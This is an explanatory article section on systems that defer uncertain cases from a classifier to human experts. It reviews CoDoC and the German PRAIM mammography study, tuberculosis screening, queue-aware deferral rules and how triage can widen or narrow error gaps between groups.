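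With few past cases, many cut-offs can look equally good. If the doctors were better on a case with a score of 0.62 and the classifier was better on the next one, at 0.71, every cut-off between the two gives the same result on the past cases, but new patients will have scores in that gap. CoDoC spreads each past case over the neighbouring scores, so the doctors' estimated advantage changes gradually and crosses zero at a definite point. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small one.

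CoDoC therefore falls between Chow's rule and triage with two estimates. It uses the doctors' accuracy, but only as an average over all readers and all images with the same score. If two mammograms score 0.4, CoDoC treats them alike, even if one shows a kind of tumour that doctors recognise easily.

### Results on stored images

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this double reading with the alternatives.

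| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, more cancers found | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The setting with fewer false alarms is the most convincing. It found about as many cancers as double reading, falsely flagged about 200 fewer healthy women, and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. The 25% may come from a slightly different setting.

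The other setting found about 14 more cancers than double reading but flagged about 250 more healthy women. Under the study's criteria, its specificity was still non-inferior, because the allowed margin was 5 percentage points, which is larger than the entire false-alarm rate of double reading. Dvijotham and colleagues also claim that CoDoC can beat double reading with only 15% of a single reader's workload. But the setting with that workload, which defers to the first reader, found 64.4% of the cancers, while double reading found 67.6%.

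In one American dataset, the classifier had lower sensitivity than the radiologists (48.3% versus 50.0%) and lower specificity (86.3% versus 88.0%). CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity and raised specificity to 91.2%, while radiologists read only about half of the mammograms. This supports the argument for deciding case by case, since someone comparing only averages would have rejected the classifier. In a second American dataset, CoDoC raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9%, while sensitivity stayed at 96.7%. That test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more miss would have lowered sensitivity by 3 points.

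CoDoC helped less with tuberculosis. At three centres in Dhaka, radiologists and five commercial classifiers had read chest X-rays to decide who needed a laboratory test. The study used records from 23,954 people, half of them for testing. For three classifiers, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the classifier alone, with little change in sensitivity. A radiologist had to read roughly one in three or four X-rays. CoDoC did not significantly improve on the two most accurate classifiers.

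To see whether a better rule could have helped these two, Dvijotham and colleagues let CoDoC choose up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer, and fitted those ranges on the test cases themselves. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the classifiers. They conclude that classifiers and doctors don't always have complementary strengths, but the test shows only that the score didn't identify the cases where the radiologists were better. A rule that also used the image might have found them. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system based on scores.

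The pooled estimate of the doctors' accuracy worked reasonably well for individual readers. In the English data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every reader, including those with no readings in the data used to fit it. But all these results come from calculations on old records. In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) call the research "purely theoretical" and note that it was not done in real clinics.

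### From stored mammograms to a national programme

The evidence for decision referral began in the same way. Ridley, in *Radiologists and AI*, reports that the study covered nearly 1.2 million stored mammograms from eight German sites, and that Vara, the company that developed the software, took part in it. According to Hospital Healthcare Europe, the classifier and radiologist together had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 93.8%, both higher than for the radiologist alone, and the classifier could decide 60.7% of the scans. *AI assistance may improve accuracy of breast cancer screening* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that the classifier had an AUC of 0.982 on the mammograms it decided. The classifier was most certain about those mammograms, so that figure isn't comparable with a radiologist's AUC on all of the mammograms.

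Stored records also often don't show whether the classifier was right to flag a woman whom the radiologists cleared, because nobody called her back for further tests at the time. No calculation can supply the missing test results, so someone has to use the classifier on current patients to find out.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, did this in the German screening programme. Their study, called PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either found it suspicious, a group of radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for further tests. A newer version of Vara's software helped in two ways:

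1. It tagged mammograms that looked clearly harmless as "normal" before the radiologist opened them.
2. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software found highly suspicious, it displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

The software never made the final decision, and radiologists still read every mammogram, so PRAIM tested advice based on the classifier's certainty, not deferral. The radiologists chose whether to use the software for each mammogram, so the two groups of women weren't randomly selected, and the table shows how much this matters.

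| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment gives more weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and what the software predicted. After adjustment, radiologists who used the software found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) without recalling more women. Before adjustment, they found about 8% more cancers, and recalls were clearly higher.

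Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment by applying it to a comparison in which the software could have had no effect. The difference was only 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias may remain. Of the one additional cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8%, which could be due to chance.

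In three earlier studies with current patients, including the Swedish MASAI trial, screening also found more cancers when a classifier was involved. Eisemann and colleagues note that the effect on recalls differed between these studies.

Eisemann and colleagues also used the PRAIM data to estimate what would happen under real deferral, by calculating the results as if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total. The adjusted number of cancers found was still 16.7% higher than without the software, and recalls were 15.0% lower. Radiologists had found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. They had recalled 68 women for each of these cancers, compared with about 6 for each cancer found among the other mammograms.

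A programme might accept that trade, but it knows about the 45 cancers only because radiologists read those mammograms. Once they stop, mistakes of this kind will be found only when a woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. The 45 also don't include any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Classifiers seem to need continued checking, because the same score can mean something different on new data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography classifier in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 stored mammograms, the classifier had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and a slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had to recalibrate the threshold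 because the new data differed from the old. A deferral rule with a fixed threshold would have the same problem, and could send the wrong women's cases to a radiologist until someone noticed.

### Doctors who see only the deferred cases

The doctors in the stored-image studies and the retinopathy study had read the whole range of cases, but under deferral they would read only those the classifier passes on. If the German programme stopped reading mammograms with a normal tag, the share showing a cancer that its radiologists now catch would rise from 6 to 14 of every 1,000 they read. The remaining harmless mammograms would also look less obviously harmless.

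Doctors might read such a pile more carefully, or they might tire sooner and recall too many women. In the English data, CoDoC deferred about a third of the mammograms and raised specificity by 0.8 percentage points over double reading. If the readers' false-alarm rate on the deferred third rose by only 2.4 points, that gain would disappear. Dvijotham and colleagues recognise the problem and call for studies in which doctors work with the system.

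It isn't clear whether a hospital should tell doctors that the classifier has deferred a case. Suppose a radiologist who is used to the ordinary mix of cases gives a mammogram a 20% probability of cancer. If cancer is 2.3 times as common among deferred mammograms, a radiologist who learns of the deferral might multiply the odds by 2.3, raising the probability to 36%. That increase would usually be too large, because it counts some of the evidence in the image twice. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues made the same mistake when they saw a classifier's predictions.

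Reading times in PRAIM suggest that a classifier's labels may influence how doctors work. Radiologists typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram with a normal tag, 30 seconds on one without a label, and 99 seconds on one that triggered an alert. They may have read the mammograms tagged normal faster because those were easier, or because they trusted the tag. The study can't separate these explanations because it could not measure reading times without the software.

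These times also show why the share of cases a classifier takes over is a poor measure of the work it saves. On average, radiologists spent 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. Among the women screened with the software, mammograms tagged normal made up 59% of the total but only about 46% of the reading time. The saving would be smaller still if radiologists slowed down when they had only difficult cases to read.

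### Shared staff and waiting queues

When doctors have limited time, the best choice for one case can depend on the others. Leitão and colleagues give the example of a fraud analyst who is better than every colleague on every kind of purchase. A rule that picks the best person for each case would send this analyst everything. Suppose the analyst errs on 5% of easy purchases and 10% of hard ones, while a colleague errs on 6% and 30%. If each has time for one purchase, the better analyst should take the hard one, because the expected number of errors is then 0.16, compared with 0.35 if they swap.

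The capped rule of Okati and colleagues handles limited time by ranking a group of cases and deferring those where deferral helps most. In many workplaces, cases arrive one at a time, and a deferred case has to wait. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* accounts for this wait with a rule that defers a case when the expected penalty for the classifier's error is higher than the combined penalties for the expert's review and the delay it causes for other cases.

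Suppose a wrong answer costs 100, a review costs 10, and each hour of waiting costs 5 per case. The expert is always right and finishes one case an hour. The classifier has a 30% chance of getting a new case wrong, so letting it decide costs 30 on average. If no more cases arrive, the cost of deferring depends on how many are already waiting for the expert.

| Cases already waiting | Cost of deferring | Cost of letting the classifier decide | Better choice |
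|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | defer |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | defer |
| 6 | 40 | 30 | classifier |

With six cases waiting, it is better to leave the new case to the classifier, even though neither the classifier nor the expert has changed. Deferring would still be better if the classifier had a 50% chance of error on the case. Deferring the new case also makes later arrivals wait longer for the expert, and the table leaves out that delay.

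When the queue has only one place left, it can be better to keep it free. Deferring the case above saves 20 if the expert can see it immediately. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the next case will be one on which the classifier errs 80% of the time. Deferring that case would save 70, so keeping the place open saves 35 on average. This is more than 20, so the first case should stay with the classifier.

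Waiting for an expert is less worthwhile when the expert makes mistakes. If the expert errs on 15% of cases like the first one, deferring them prevents only 15 errors per 100 cases, and a queue of two cases is enough to make the classifier the better choice. Fatigue also reduces the benefit of deferring. In the study that Mou and colleagues cite, radiologists correctly cleared fewer healthy patients as the morning went on. A hospital that ignores the queue and fatigue would tend to defer the most cases when its doctors are busiest and most tired.

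*To Defer or Not to Defer?* tested a deferral rule that accounts for the queue of questions waiting for the expert. The test used medical questions answered by a small language model. When the expert could answer each deferred question before the next one arrived, the rule had no advantage over one that ignored the queue. Once questions began to pile up, the rule that ignored the queue did much worse. The study assumed that experts are always right, so it did not measure the effect of human error.

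Deferral also limits what a system can learn while it is running, because in this setting it gets feedback on the language model's answers only when an expert reviews them. If the model is right 80% of the time at some level of confidence, there is still an 11% chance that its first ten reviewed answers at that level are all correct. A system that estimated the model's accuracy from these ten answers alone would stop deferring such questions, and would then get no more reviews that could correct its estimate. The proposed method avoids this by assuming the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. It therefore defers more at first and relies on the model more as evidence builds up.

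A screening programme that stopped reading mammograms the classifier tagged as normal would face the same difficulty. It could deal with this by having radiologists read a random sample, which would use some of the time the classifier saves.

### A fair expert in a less fair system

Even if deferral makes a system more accurate overall, it may not help every group equally. In their test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often the system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English with how often it wrongly flagged other harmless tweets. They simulated the experts and used a language model to guess which tweets were in African-American English.

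| Expert | Gap for the expert alone | Gap for the classifier and expert combined |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate on both groups of tweets | 0.03 | 0.449 |
| Less accurate on tweets not in African-American English | 0.084 | 0.151 |

The classifier alone had a gap of 0.226. Triage with an almost perfectly even-handed expert nearly doubled that gap, but triage with a less even-handed expert reduced it.

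An invented example shows how a fair expert can widen the gap in error rates between two groups. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40 of 100 harmless tweets in group A and 20 of 100 in group B, a gap of 0.20. Its confidence is high on the mistakes in group A and low on those in group B. Triage therefore sends the 20 mistakes in group B to the expert, who corrects 19, and leaves the mistakes in group A with the classifier. The system now wrongly flags 40 tweets in group A and 1 in group B, a gap of 0.39.

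In this example, nobody in group A is worse off, and the system makes fewer mistakes overall. The gap grows because only group B benefits from the expert. Mozannar and Sontag don't report the rates for each group alongside these gaps, so we can't tell whether the same thing happened in their test. If it did, better calibration within each group would help, because the confident mistakes in group A would then also reach the expert.

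Joint training did not produce a significantly smaller gap than triage. Mozannar and Sontag point out that joint training makes it easier to add a fairness requirement for the whole system, because developers can still change the classifier. Madras and colleagues had added such a requirement with their penalty. With triage, developers can adjust only the deferral rule, for example by deferring more tweets from the group that the classifier treats worse. This would take more of the expert's time and require knowing or guessing each author's group.

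Deferral can also reduce differences between groups without any such information. In the English mammograms, the classifier had much lower specificity than the readers for women over 70. CoDoC had no access to the women's ages, but it deferred more of these women because their scores more often fell in the range where readers did better. That recovered much of the lost specificity, though CoDoC still did no better than the readers in this age group. A rule that relies on scores can help only if the classifier's weakness shows up in its scores. Such a rule would miss the confident mistakes in the example with tweets.
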